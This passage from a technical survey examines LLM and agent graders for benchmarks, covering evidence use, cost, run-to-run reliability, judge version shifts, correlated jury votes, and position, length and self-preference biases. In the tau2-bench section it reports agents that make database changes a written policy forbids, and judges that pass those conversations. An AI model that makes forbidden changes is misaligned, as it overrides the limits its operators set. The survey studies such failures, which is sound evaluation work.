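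In the tests with a rubric, judging one step at a time instead of the whole record raised GPT-5.4's success rate on process faults from 37% to 56% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24% to 55%, although neither model looked anything up. As with locating files in DevAI, the benefit came from narrowing what the judge looked at. Judging whole records worked better for a few faults that depend on context, such as drifting off the topic. The test also gives the judge the edited step, whereas a grader in use has to examine every step and can wrongly report a fault at each one.

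### Correct evidence, wrong verdict

If missing evidence were the main problem, a judge should improve when it receives the right answer. Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *AgentJudgeBench*, tested this on 3,808 workflows, in which a model has to plan a series of tool calls. A program compares each plan with a verified reference plan and scores its choice of tools, the inputs to each tool, the order of the calls, and how much of the request they cover. Six judges mark the same four qualities, with and without seeing the reference. For a program score $p$ and a judge's mark $\ell$, the alignment is

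$$1 - |p - \ell|$$

On hard requests without a reference, all six judges averaged between 77% and 82% alignment, regardless of their size. Verma and colleagues call this a structural ceiling, but the marking scale may explain part of it. The program can give any score from 0 to 1, while a judge can only give 0, 0.5 or 1. If a plan includes three of the four tools it needs, the program scores its coverage at 0.75, and the best alignment a judge can reach is 75%. Harder requests probably lead to more partly correct plans, so alignment could fall even if the judges made no more mistakes.

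Seeing the reference lowered alignment by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Verma and colleagues suggest that these judges relied on the reference too heavily. This can't be the whole explanation, because the program scores plans against the same reference, so following it faithfully should raise alignment. The judges may instead have had the right evidence but deducted too much for small departures from it, for example by giving a 0 where the program gives 0.75.

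*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) found a clearer case of the same problem using tau2-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. An agent can change bookings and orders in a database, but a written policy forbids some changes. Im collected 2,160 conversations and compared several graders. The benchmark's own program checks the final database against the correct one. A single-pass judge reads the conversation, sometimes with the policy. A simple rule compares whether the task called for a change with whether the agent made one.

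The benchmark's program and the main judge, GPT-4.1-mini, agreed on 56.2% of conversations. The judge passed 92.3% of those that the program failed. Im and one other person then labeled 120 conversations. They found 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change and 55 that were correct in every respect. The judges in this table read the full conversations.

| Grader | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct conversations failed (of 55) |
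|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's program | 0 | 9 |

The policy contains exactly the information a judge needs to recognize a forbidden change. Providing it made no useful difference to the weaker model's grading, and it led the stronger model to mark most of the correct conversations as failures. These judges received the policy directly, but an agent grader that looked it up would still have to apply it.

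The simple rule has an unfair advantage here, because it is given the answer that the judges have to work out from the policy. It also can't check the details. It missed 29 of the 53 conversations in which people found a wrong decision about changing the database. In 25 of those 29, a change was due and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. Still, one reliable fact about each task helped more than a long document that the judge applied badly.

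The same study shows how a faulty tool can mislead a checker. Im also tested a safeguard that reviewed changes before they were made, using a record that kept only the first 800 characters of each message. In one conversation, the order's status began at character 950. The safeguard rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly on the ground that nothing confirmed the status. It could not detect that the status was in the text the program had cut.

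### When a check improves the verdict

The two ways of going wrong can be put into one formula. Let $q$ be the chance that a tool returns a true finding, and $w$ the chance that the grader follows the finding to the verdict it supports. If each finding has two possible values and points to one of two verdicts, the grader's accuracy is

$$A = qw + (1-q)(1-w)$$

The second term covers cases in which the tool and the grader both err and their errors cancel out. With $q$ and $w$ both at 0.9, accuracy is 82%. If either falls to 0.6, accuracy drops to 58%, and a single-pass judge that is right 70% of the time would then be more accurate. These numbers are illustrative, but the error counts in *AJ-Bench* suggest that $w$ is often the weaker factor once a grader has suitable tools.

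A check has a good chance of helping with the hovering push, because a tool can measure the gap, and the grader then needs little further judgment to reach a verdict.

But the tool can also make errors that the grader won't notice. A tracker outlines objects in a flat picture, so if the gripper stops a centimeter from the mug, on the side nearer the camera, the two outlines overlap and the tracker appears to show contact. The agent grader then wrongly passes the clip, with a measurement that appears to support its decision. Depth estimates could reveal the gap, but only if they are accurate to within a centimeter.

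Tools help much less when the question is how to apply a standard. If the gripper touches the mug lightly and the mug shoots off the table, a tracker can measure the mug's speed, but the grader still has to decide how much speed is too much for such a light touch, without knowing the mug's weight. If the gripper pushes the table and the mug falls off, everyone may agree on what happened and still disagree about whether the model followed the instruction. More evidence can't settle these questions, but a clearer rubric might. In *AgentJudgeBench*, a detailed rubric raised alignment by up to 6.5 points for one pairing of judge and planning model, though another pairing gained less and did worse on hard requests.

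### What a verdict costs

Zhuge and colleagues give the most complete cost comparison. The table shows their totals divided by the 1,095 verdicts needed to judge three code-writing agents on 365 requirements each.

| Grader | Total cost | Cost per verdict | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three experts, with discussion | $1,297.50 | $1.18 | 86.5 hours of work |
| Agent grader | $30.58 | 2.8 cents | 118 minutes |
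| Single-pass judge | $29.63 | 2.7 cents | 11 minutes |

The human figure assumes pay of $15 an hour, which is low for AI experts, but it covers three people and a long debate. At the same rate, one expert working alone would cost about 26 cents per verdict, still roughly nine times as much as the agent grader.

The agent grader cost almost the same as the single-pass judge because it read only selected files, while the judge received much more text at once. It was still about eleven times slower. A grader that adds to its reading instead of narrowing it can cost far more. If the first call contains $c$ units of text and images, each tool result adds $d$ more, and the model receives the whole history at every call, then $T$ calls process

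$$Tc + \frac{T(T-1)}{2}\,d$$

units of input. With $c$ = 10,000, $d$ = 2,000 and ten calls, that is 190,000 units, or 19 times as much as a single pass. Discounts for repeated input can reduce the bill, but extra calls soon add up when a benchmark has thousands of clips. Shi and colleagues cite their budget as the reason for running only two models as agent graders in their main test.

Simpler graders can be much cheaper. Im paid $5.10 to have GPT-4.1-mini judge all 2,160 conversations with the policy, using two calls per conversation, for about a quarter of a cent each. The simple rule needed no model calls, though someone had to specify in advance which tasks required a change.

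A benchmark maker could save money by running a tracker and a single-pass judge on every clip and using the agent grader only where the two disagree. This would work for a hovering push that the tracker catches and the judge misses. But if the gap lies along the camera's line of sight, both may miss it, and the clip would never reach the agent grader. The maker would therefore also need to send the agent grader a random sample of the clips on which the tracker and judge agree.

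## Whether the same video gets the same score twice

A benchmark might pass the hovering push video on Monday and fail the same file on Friday. The difference must come from the grading, and it usually has one of four causes, each of which needs its own test.

| What changed | How to measure its effect |
|---|---|
| Only the run | Grade the same clips several times with identical settings and count the changed verdicts |
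| The temperature or the wording of the prompt | Change one of them, repeat the runs, and compare the majority verdicts |
| The judge model | Have two models grade the same clips, then compare their average scores and their verdicts on each clip |
| The version of the judge model | Grade a fixed set of clips with both versions and average the differences |

Test-retest reliability measures only how far a grader agrees with itself when it scores the same unchanged items again. Most of the evidence below comes from text, so it shows which kinds of variation to expect for video but not how large they are.

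### Running the same judge again

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its own majority verdict on the same question. For the median question, only 4% to 6% of verdicts differed, but the figure was above 20% for 8 of the 29 questions and reached 56% for one. The test was hard because both answers were usually good. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so some of the changes may be due to order rather than chance.

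Yagubyan concludes that about one comparison in seven would change on a second run. That estimate is probably too low, because the first run can also give the minority verdict. If a judge prefers the same answer in 80% of trials, two runs disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Based on the published figures, two runs would disagree on between 14% and 23% of the questions.

Giving a judge more evidence can make it less stable. In *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks*, Zhang, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) had judges grade saved records of two data-analysis agents five times each. Judges that read only the text of the answers gave the same verdict in all five runs for 92% of cases, compared with 82% for judges that read the full record, including the agents' tool calls. More than half of that gap comes from one setting, in which Qwen3 32B judged style and was stable on only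 20% of cases. Without that setting, the 82% would be about 88%.

The less stable judges still performed better. In a test with reference labels, the full-record judge wrongly flagged 4 of 39 sound cases, and the text-only judge wrongly flagged 19. A set of fixed string-matching rules gave the same verdicts on every run but wrongly flagged all 39.

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found much the same with two small models that run on a local computer. Each model scored 300 short answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama 3 8B gave identical scores in all three runs for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. Llama's scores were more repeatable but less accurate. The correlation with the average of nine human ratings was only 0.28 for Llama and 0.34 for Qwen, and Llama scored the answers 23 points too high on average, compared with 10 for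 Qwen.

### Temperature and wording

The temperature setting controls how randomly a model chooses each word. At zero, the model should always choose the most likely word and so give the same output each time. When Yagubyan lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, the share of minority verdicts fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for one judge, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other. Yagubyan thinks the likely cause is small rounding differences on the provider's servers, which can depend on what other requests the servers are processing at the same time. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) also saw scores vary at temperature zero with a fixed random seed in *MÖVE*, a benchmark of language models for German public administration.

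Setting a judge's temperature to zero can hide how close a verdict was. Suppose a judge fails the hovering-push clip in 55% of runs at temperature 1. At zero, it may fail the clip every time.

The prompt's wording also matters. Yagubyan reworded the prompt to ask for the same judgment and tried the new version on ten questions with both judges. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Each majority came from only 20 trials, so on close questions it could have changed by chance, and the true effect of the wording may be smaller.

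### Replacing the judge

The two judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* preferred the same answer on 22 of the 29 questions (76%), with a Cohen's kappa of 0.51. Their preferences were majorities over 50 trials, which averaged out most of the random variation. The remaining disagreement therefore mainly reflects a consistent difference between the models, although both come from the same company.

Dalerci and colleagues ran one judge ten times on a set of items and had three judges from different companies score the same items. The scores for an item typically varied two to four times as much between judges as between runs. In the cases with the largest gaps, the judges were applying different standards. One accepted a claim as faithful to a source only if the source stated it explicitly, while another accepted reasonable inferences.

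The most thorough study of such differences is *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026), a pre-registered audit, with hypotheses and analysis fixed before data collection. Twelve models each scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models differed greatly in severity, the distance between a model's average score and the human average. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human average and the most severe 189 below it.

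The usual validation figure, correlation with human scores, would not have shown this. It was between 0.47 and 0.56 for all twelve judges, and it doesn't change when a judge deducts 100 points from every essay.

New versions of a judge also changed the scores.

| Old judge → new judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 |
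| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain, and the two Sonnet updates went in opposite directions. Sunkavalli reached every model through one hosting platform, so changes in the platform's software may have contributed, as they could for most benchmark makers. On a live benchmark such as HarnessEval-W, where the grader can change over time, a shift like this could by itself lower a world model's score.

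Such shifts are easy to detect by scoring the same essays with both versions. In Sunkavalli's simulations, 20 essays were enough to detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, while detecting the 19-point shift took about 100. But this requires access to the old version, and the provider withdrew Sonnet 4 from Sunkavalli's account partway through the study.

A newer judge does not necessarily grade better. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested four successive releases of the MiniMax M2 model on three sets of paired answers with human preferences. From one release to the next, accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points, and none of the nine changes was statistically significant. In the Qwen3 family, by contrast, going from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters raised accuracy on one set from 46% to 62%. The MiniMax releases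 could still have given different verdicts, because if a new version corrects 50 mistakes and makes 50 others, 100 verdicts change but accuracy stays the same.

### What repetition can remove

Sunkavalli also split the variance of the essay scores by cause:

| Cause | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays and between their topics | 60.2% |
| The judge's overall severity | 16.7% |
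| The judge's reaction to a particular essay or topic | 15.3% |
| The individual run | 7.8% |

Averaging several runs of one judge reduces only the last share. With $J$ judges and $K$ runs each, the standard deviation of the average score around what a typical judge would give is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_J^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{JK}}$$

where $\sigma_J^2$ is the variance due to the judge (7,764 in the audit, combining the two middle rows) and $\sigma_R^2$ the variance due to the run (1,877). One run of one judge gives a standard deviation of 98 points. Three runs of the same judge lower it only to 92, and even endless runs would leave it at 88. One run from each of three different judges gives 57, at about the same cost as three runs of one.

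This calculation measures distance from the typical judge, not from the truth. The twelve judges averaged 88 points below the human scores, so adding more of them would lead to a very stable number that is 88 points too low. In Sunkavalli's words, "replication sharpens a biased number". (The human scores came from websites where students submit practice essays, so they are themselves an imperfect standard.)

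The split also hides errors that all the judges share. If all twelve overrate an essay because of its elegant vocabulary, the analysis counts that error in the first row, as if the essay were better.

### Why five votes can be worth little more than one

Shared errors also limit what a majority vote can do. Suppose each of $K$ votes has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two votes have correlation $r$. The variance of the average vote is

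$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K}\big(1 + (K-1)r\big)$$

With independent errors, $K_{\text{eff}}$ votes would have an average with variance $\sigma^2/K_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes that the jury is worth:

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1+(K-1)r}$$

Five votes at $r = 0.7$ are equivalent to 5/3.8, or about 1.3, independent votes. Adding more votes hardly helps, because $K_{\text{eff}}$ cannot exceed $1/r$, which is about 1.4 here.

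A correlation of 0.7 between the errors in two calls to the same judge is realistic. When Yang and colleagues sampled the same judge repeatedly, the error correlation was 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models. The errors were correlated because a judge gets some items wrong almost every time, not because the calls influenced one another.

For the smallest Qwen3 model, juries of one, three and five votes were right 46.3%, 47.5% and 48.2% of the time. The increase from one vote to five is about eight of 419 items. If the votes had been independent, a jury of five should have been right only about 43% of the time, less often than a single vote, because majority voting amplifies the errors of a judge that is wrong more often than right. Yang and colleagues predicted jury accuracy with a different formula, which uses the same correlation and also accounts for the majority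 rule. Its predictions were within 2 percentage points of every result for juries made from one model.

Mixing models helps, but less than their number suggests, because they often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

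On each of Kohli's three main datasets, the best single judge did about as well as the panel or better. But a benchmark maker needs reference labels to identify that judge, and without them a panel gives some protection against choosing a bad one. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product data for online shops, a panel of 21 judge configurations was worth only about 2.6 independent votes but still beat each of its members. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a model from another family helps more than adding another prompt for the same model.

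#### A debate with missing logs

Yang and colleagues combined judges in another way, by having pairs exchange rebuttals for up to three rounds. When they paired the smallest Qwen3 model with one of three stronger models, accuracy rose by 29 to 32 percentage points between the first round and the final verdict. For pairs from the same family and pairs of top models, the gain was at most 5 points.

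The arguments may not have caused the large gains. A program called a parser searched each judge's reply for a verdict. When it failed in the first round, it recorded answer A by default, and when it failed later, it kept the previous verdict. The team saved neither the replies nor a record of the failures. If the parser often couldn't read the small model's first-round replies, part of the gain could come from replacing these default verdicts with real ones.

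Even if the parser worked, the weaker judge, the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, may simply have adopted GLM-5.1's verdicts. Qwen3 reached 89.7% after debating GLM-5.1, which scored 90.0% alone on the same benchmark. If Qwen3 did adopt those verdicts, the benchmark maker could skip the debate and use GLM-5.1.

### When an agent takes a different path

Unlike a single-pass judge, an agent grader selects its own evidence, so it can collect different evidence each time it scores the same video. In AxE Bench, the VLM may flag the contact between gripper and mug as uncertain in one run but not in the next, so the tracker checks it only once. RoboGaze's router and HarnessEval-W's parent agent can also select different checks each time. The video's two scores are then based on different evidence, even if every tool always gives the same output for the same input.

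If $c$ is the chance that the grader checks the contact, $s$ the chance that it fails the clip after checking, and $b$ the chance that it fails the clip without checking, then it fails the clip with probability

$$P = cs + (1-c)b$$

and two runs disagree with probability $2P(1-P)$. Say the grader catches the hovering push 95% of the time when it checks contact and 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it always checks, two runs disagree 9.5% of the time. If it checks in only 70% of runs, they disagree 42% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that making some checks compulsory could improve repeatability more than a better tracker would.

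Small differences early in a run can grow. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) examined 60,000 attempts by agents to fix software bugs. Repeated attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text and led to quite different solutions. These agents weren't grading, but a grader that plans its own checks works in a similar way.

There is little repeat-run data on agent graders, and the best of it comes from software, not video. *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.5 in a coding tool to inspect the files and work records that other agents had produced. Two runs of this grader on 50 tasks differed in 3.3% of 941 decisions, with a kappa of 0.91. The grader was much more consistent than the judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, but the results aren't directly comparable because Li and colleagues' criteria have explicit conditions for passing,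 whereas Yagubyan's judges had to choose between two good answers.

Even so, the headline scores changed more between the two runs than the decisions did. Under strict scoring, a task counts only if it meets every criterion, so one changed decision can change the result for the whole task. Three strict scores moved by 2, 4 and 6 points, which are net changes of one, two and three tasks out of 50. A video benchmark that fails a clip for any fault would have the same weakness.

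Li and colleagues also had people make the same 941 decisions. Each run disagreed with people about as often as it disagreed with the other run. These rates imply that about half of a run's disagreements with people also appeared in the other run, so averaging the runs would not remove them.

Two other repeat tests are less informative. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran one model-based evaluation process three times on 40 comparisons, and all three runs chose the same outcome 76.3% of the time. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) repeated its grading three times on saved attempts by two models. Each model's scores had a standard deviation below 1 point, and the study reports that the ranking never changed. However, in the first run both models scored about 41.5% and were separated by roughly a hundredth of a point.

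### Which ranks can be told apart

Random variation matters less for an average than for a single clip. In *RubricAtlas* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write research reports, the score of one report varied between two runs with a standard deviation of about 4.1 points. For an average over 98 tasks this shrinks to 0.42, because independent errors shrink with the square root of the number of tasks. Two agents then need to be about 1.2 points apart before run-to-run variation becomes an unlikely explanation for the gap. (The second run also shortened the wording of some criteria, so the figure includes a little more than pure repetition.)

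For pass-or-fail verdicts there is an equally simple rule. If two runs disagree on a share $d$ of the clips, and the benchmark has $n$ clips per model, the 95% margin that run-to-run variation adds to the gap between two pass rates is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

HarnessEval-W has 330 cases. With that many clips, a disagreement rate of 15% gives a margin of 4.2 percentage points, and the 3.3% rate found in *SkillForgeBench* would give a margin of 2.0 points. Both calculations assume that verdicts on different clips vary independently.

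The choice of test items also adds uncertainty. Dalerci and colleagues estimated this uncertainty for 39 language models by repeatedly drawing random samples from the test items and recalculating the scores. They counted two models as distinguishable if their 95% intervals didn't overlap.

| Task | Models tied with the leader | Neighboring ranks that can be told apart |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 0 | 7 of 38 |
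| Question answering | 15 | 2 of 38 |
| Topic extraction | 6 | 1 of 38 |
| All three combined | 9 | 6 of 38 |

A reader who picks the top model for question answering may therefore be choosing among 16 models that the test can't tell apart. But requiring the models' intervals not to overlap is too strict. It needs a gap about 40% larger than a direct test of the difference would, and comparing the models item by item would distinguish even closer pairs.

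These intervals already include much of the judge's random variation, because each resampled score contains the random error of its run. They don't include the effect of choosing a different judge, and neither does any other interval calculated from one judge's scores, however many clips it covers.

Changing the judge often leaves the order of the models intact, since a severe judge tends to lower every model's score. The second judge in *RubricAtlas* scored reports 8 points lower on average, but reversed only 1 of the 36 pairs of agents that the first judge had placed more than 1 point apart. In *SkillForgeBench*, replacing GPT-5.5 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge left the order of three models unchanged on all six scores. But the evidence for an order can become much weaker even when the order stays the same. On strict completion with written guidance, Opus 4.8 led GLM-5.2 by five tasks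 under one judge (52% to 42%) and by one task under the other (30% to 28%).

Repeating a whole benchmark can change the outputs as well as the grading. *EVA-Bench* (2026), which tests voice agents, separated the two effects by repeating both the conversations and the grading. On scores from model judges, the judge accounted for 5.5% to 37.5% of the variance, and differences between repeated conversations accounted for 40.4% to 80.4%. A video world model can also produce a different rollout each time, so a benchmark maker has to save the original clips and grade them again to find out how much of a change in score is due to the grader.

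## Systematic bias in graders

Repeated grading averages out noise, but a grader that never checks for contact will pass the hovering push every time. For a benchmark that compares systems, the measured score of system $i$ has four parts:

$$\hat{s}_i = s_i + b + d_i + e_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the true score, $b$ the bias that the grader applies to every system, $d_i$ the extra bias for or against system $i$, and $e_i$ the noise. More clips and more runs shrink $e_i$ only. The gap between two systems is

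$$\hat{s}_A - \hat{s}_B = (s_A - s_B) + (d_A - d_B) + (e_A - e_B)$$

The shared bias $b$ drops out, so a grader that is equally harsh on every model still ranks them correctly. Ranking errors come from $d_A - d_B$, which can be large even when the grader applies the same rule to every clip. Suppose the grader passes all hovering pushes and judges everything else correctly. Model A gets 60% of its clips right and produces hovering pushes in another 20%, while model B gets 70% right and produces them in another 5%. The grader then gives A 80% and B 75%, which reverses their true order.

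### Position

A language model reads its prompt as one sequence, so when it compares two answers, it reads the second with the first already in context. Swapping the answers and asking again tests whether their order affects its judgment.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) ran this test with twelve judges on 2,205 pairs of text answers in seven languages. Its position score averages +1 for each win by the first answer, −1 for each win by the second, and 0 for a tie. The table shows five of the judges.

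| Judge | Position score | Verdicts unchanged by the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.48 | 31.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.19 | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.01 | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | −0.07 | 83.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00 | 87.4% |

The larger commercial models have little position bias on average, but the average can be near zero even when order affects many verdicts, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Qwen3-32B changed almost a third of its verdicts when the answers were swapped, with about as many changes in each direction. Each judge saw each order only once, so some of those changes are ordinary run-to-run variation.

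If a grader picks a given answer with probability $p$, two independent verdicts disagree at a rate of $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 50%. Chance alone can't explain a higher rate. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four older families of open models and found that 55.4% of pairs got a different winner when the order of the answers was swapped. For Gemma 2 the figure was 78.8%, so its verdicts must have depended on the order.

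The usual remedy is to judge every pair in both orders and count a reversal as a tie. This cancels the bias but requires twice as many calls and loses some information. With Awuni and colleagues' judges, more than half of all comparisons became ties, including any where the order outweighed a real preference. Showing each pair once in random order takes half as many calls and also keeps the bias from favoring one system, but individual verdicts remain unreliable. The greatest risk comes from a fixed order, as in the standard loading of RewardBench, which always puts the better answer first.

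Graders such as HarnessEval-W, AxE Bench and RoboGaze score one clip at a time, so they cannot confuse the first clip with the second. The order in which they receive their evidence could still affect their scores.

### Length

Long answers contain more points that a judge can credit, and they look thorough. In the same set of comparisons, Mikhailov and colleagues' AI judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time and people chose it 60.2% of the time. The gap depended on how much the answers differed in length. When assessing overall quality, the judges chose the longer answer 0.2 percentage points less often than people did if the lengths differed by less than a quarter, but 9.1 percentage points more often if one answer was at least twice as long.

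Newer models also rank longer answers higher. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight current models answer 620 questions from practicing physicians, then had each model rank all eight answers to every question. Each doubling of an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places higher. This can't yet be called bias, because the longer answers may have been more complete and the physicians haven't finished reviewing the answers.

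To check whether a grader rewards length itself or the information in longer answers, a tester can add sentences that contain no new information and see whether the score rises. Ansari and colleagues cite a cruder test from earlier work on clinical text, which paired long answers with unrelated questions. Some judges still scored those answers highly. Once benchmark makers know the size of the effect, they can limit the length of outputs, compare only outputs of similar length, or subtract the estimated effect.

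For video, the tester could hold the last frame of the mug on the floor for two more seconds. The extra seconds add no new events, so the score shouldn't change. It might change in either direction, since fewer frames would show the push if the judge samples 8 frames regardless of duration. The suspiciously high ranks of the Sora clips in *WorldReasonBench* suggest this is worth testing.

### Self-preference

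A judge built on the best model should often prefer that model's answers, so counting how often it does so is not enough to show favoritism. Several recent studies therefore hold answer quality constant, each in a different way.

Ansari and colleagues keep the answer fixed and change the judge. If $r_{kj}$ is the rank that judge $k$ gives to model $j$'s answer, and there are $J$ judges, the bias of judge $j$ on one question is

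$$D_j = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{k \neq j} r_{kj} - r_{jj}$$

A positive value means the judge ranks its own model's answer higher than the other judges do. All eight judges had a positive value, and the average was +1.22 places out of a possible seven. The table shows five of the judges. Its two columns of ranks are calculated from the published win rates and biases.

| Judge | Own answer beats a competitor | Rank from other judges | Rank from own judge | Bias |
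|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 4.7 | 1.7 | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 3.7 | 1.4 | +2.22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 2.0 | 1.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 6.6 | 5.9 | +0.73 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 7.0 | 6.7 | +0.32 |

Other judges also rank Opus's answers near the top, so its high win rate when judging itself doesn't establish that it is the most biased judge. Both Qwen judges rank their own weak answers slightly higher than other judges do, a bias that win rates alone would miss. The bias figures are also hard to compare with each other, because an answer that other judges rank second can rise by only one place. Opus's bias of +0.97 is therefore almost at its maximum.

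The figures are also slightly too high. When a judge moves its own answer up by $\delta$ places, the other seven answers move down by $\delta/7$ on average, so each judge's favoritism worsens the outside ranks of the other judges' answers. Correcting for this lowers 1.22 to about 1.07, which is still substantial.

That figure comes from anonymous answers, so hiding the names didn't prevent the bias. Showing the names lowered the bias by 0.09 places, and removing the rubric left it about the same (+1.26 on a smaller sample).

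Awuni and colleagues show that the wrong comparison can give a misleading measure of a judge's bias toward its own model family. When they compared a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families, Qwen 2.5 appeared heavily biased (+0.160) and Yi 1.5 not at all (−0.004), but these scores almost exactly track the quality of each family's answers. Comparing how different judges treat the same family's answers gave Qwen and Yi the same bias, 7.6 percentage points, and a range of 3.4 to 8.4 across the four families. The effect barely changed when they added human verdicts to control for quality, although the two annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs. Mikhailov and colleagues also compared judges with people on the same pairs. In nine of twelve combinations of judge and related model, the judge favored the related model by 5 to 11 points more than people did. Llama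 3.3 70B slightly disfavored its own answers.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* reaches a more skeptical conclusion. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out that the questions a model answers badly are also questions it judges badly. A judge that votes for its own wrong answer may simply be guessing. They therefore replaced the judge's answer with an equally wrong answer from another model and measured how much the judge's support fell:

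$$\Delta = s(\text{own wrong answer}) - s(\text{other model's wrong answer})$$

where $s$ is the probability of a vote for that answer over a better one. Across four earlier experiments that they repeated, uncertainty explained an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. What was left grew with model size on one set of open-ended questions. For Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters it was zero or slightly negative, and it rose to 4.9 points at 7 billion, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion.

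This doesn't refute Ansari and colleagues. A judge that guessed would place its own answers at random in the ranking, so Qwen's weak answers might well rise, but strong answers would tend to fall. The strong answers from Opus and Terra rose too. The better reading is that older estimates of self-preference were too high for small judges, and that capable judges really do prefer text like their own.

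Familiarity is the most likely cause of self-preference. In Awuni and colleagues' data, a judge assigned about twice the probability per token to text from its own family as to other text, and accounting for this reduced the family effect by 61%. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), models judged selections instead of written text, which removes most clues of style. Self-preference then disappeared when authorship was hidden. Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score and labeling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it. Hiding authorship is therefore sensible, but it can't hide a familiar style. It is more effective to exclude each judge's scores for its own family, or to use judges from families that aren't in the comparison.

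#### Does it apply to video?

*UniVBench* (2026) argues that self-preference doesn't arise in its tests because the judge, a VLM, differs in design and training data from the video generators it grades. This is plausible if self-preference comes from familiar wording, but less certain if a company trains its generator on captions or ratings from its own VLM, since the generator might then learn to produce what that VLM rewards.

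The closest evidence on whether graders favor their own company's models comes from still images, and it is reassuring. In *VIF-Bench* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 each scored their own company's image generators lower than the other judge did. Gemini gave Google's Nano Banana Pro an average of 6.80 out of 10, while GPT-5 gave it 7.13. GPT-5 gave OpenAI's two generators about 0.1 points less than Gemini did.

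A model may also judge videos it made itself. In *VibeVideoBench*, Diao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had nine agent systems produce videos by writing code, and used three of the underlying models as judges. With each judge's average severity subtracted, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol each scored their own videos about 0.1 points higher on a five-point scale than the other two judges did, and Gemini 4 Argon scored its own 0.04 points higher. But Argon is harsher on weak systems than the other judges are, and Flash and Sol are both weak here. When Flash and Sol are compared only with each other, the excess falls to 0.04 for Flash and disappears for Sol. The published averages are therefore poor evidence for or against self-preference.

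### Severity and leniency

Rubrics rarely define exactly how bad a fault must be to count, so each judge applies its own threshold. Testers can measure this by having several judges score the same items and comparing their averages. In Sunkavalli's study of essays, those averages differed by more than 200 points out of 1,000. Diao and colleagues' three judges averaged 3.61, 4.01 and 4.03 out of 5 on the same videos.

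A grader's severity can hide its preference for its own answers. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own medical answers 0.75 points lower than other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5. But it still ranked them more than two places higher than the other judges did, because it was even stricter with its competitors' answers.

A judge's severity matters when different judges score different systems, when a new version replaces the judge partway through, or when a score has to clear a fixed threshold. In Diao and colleagues' study, the judges ranked the nine systems almost exactly as people did. But when people called both videos in a pair bad, the judges' scores still averaged 3.81, almost the same as for pairs with a clear winner (3.83). With a pass mark of 3.5, at least one video would have passed in 96% of the pairs that people called bad.

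Leniency can also narrow the differences between systems' scores. The gap between the best and worst system was 0.89 points with Argon as the judge and 0.46 with Flash. Subtracting each judge's average score corrects for severity but leaves these gaps unchanged. Rescaling the scores or converting them to ranks corrects for the narrowing, but setting the pass mark still requires labeled examples.

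### Confirmation bias in graders that use tools

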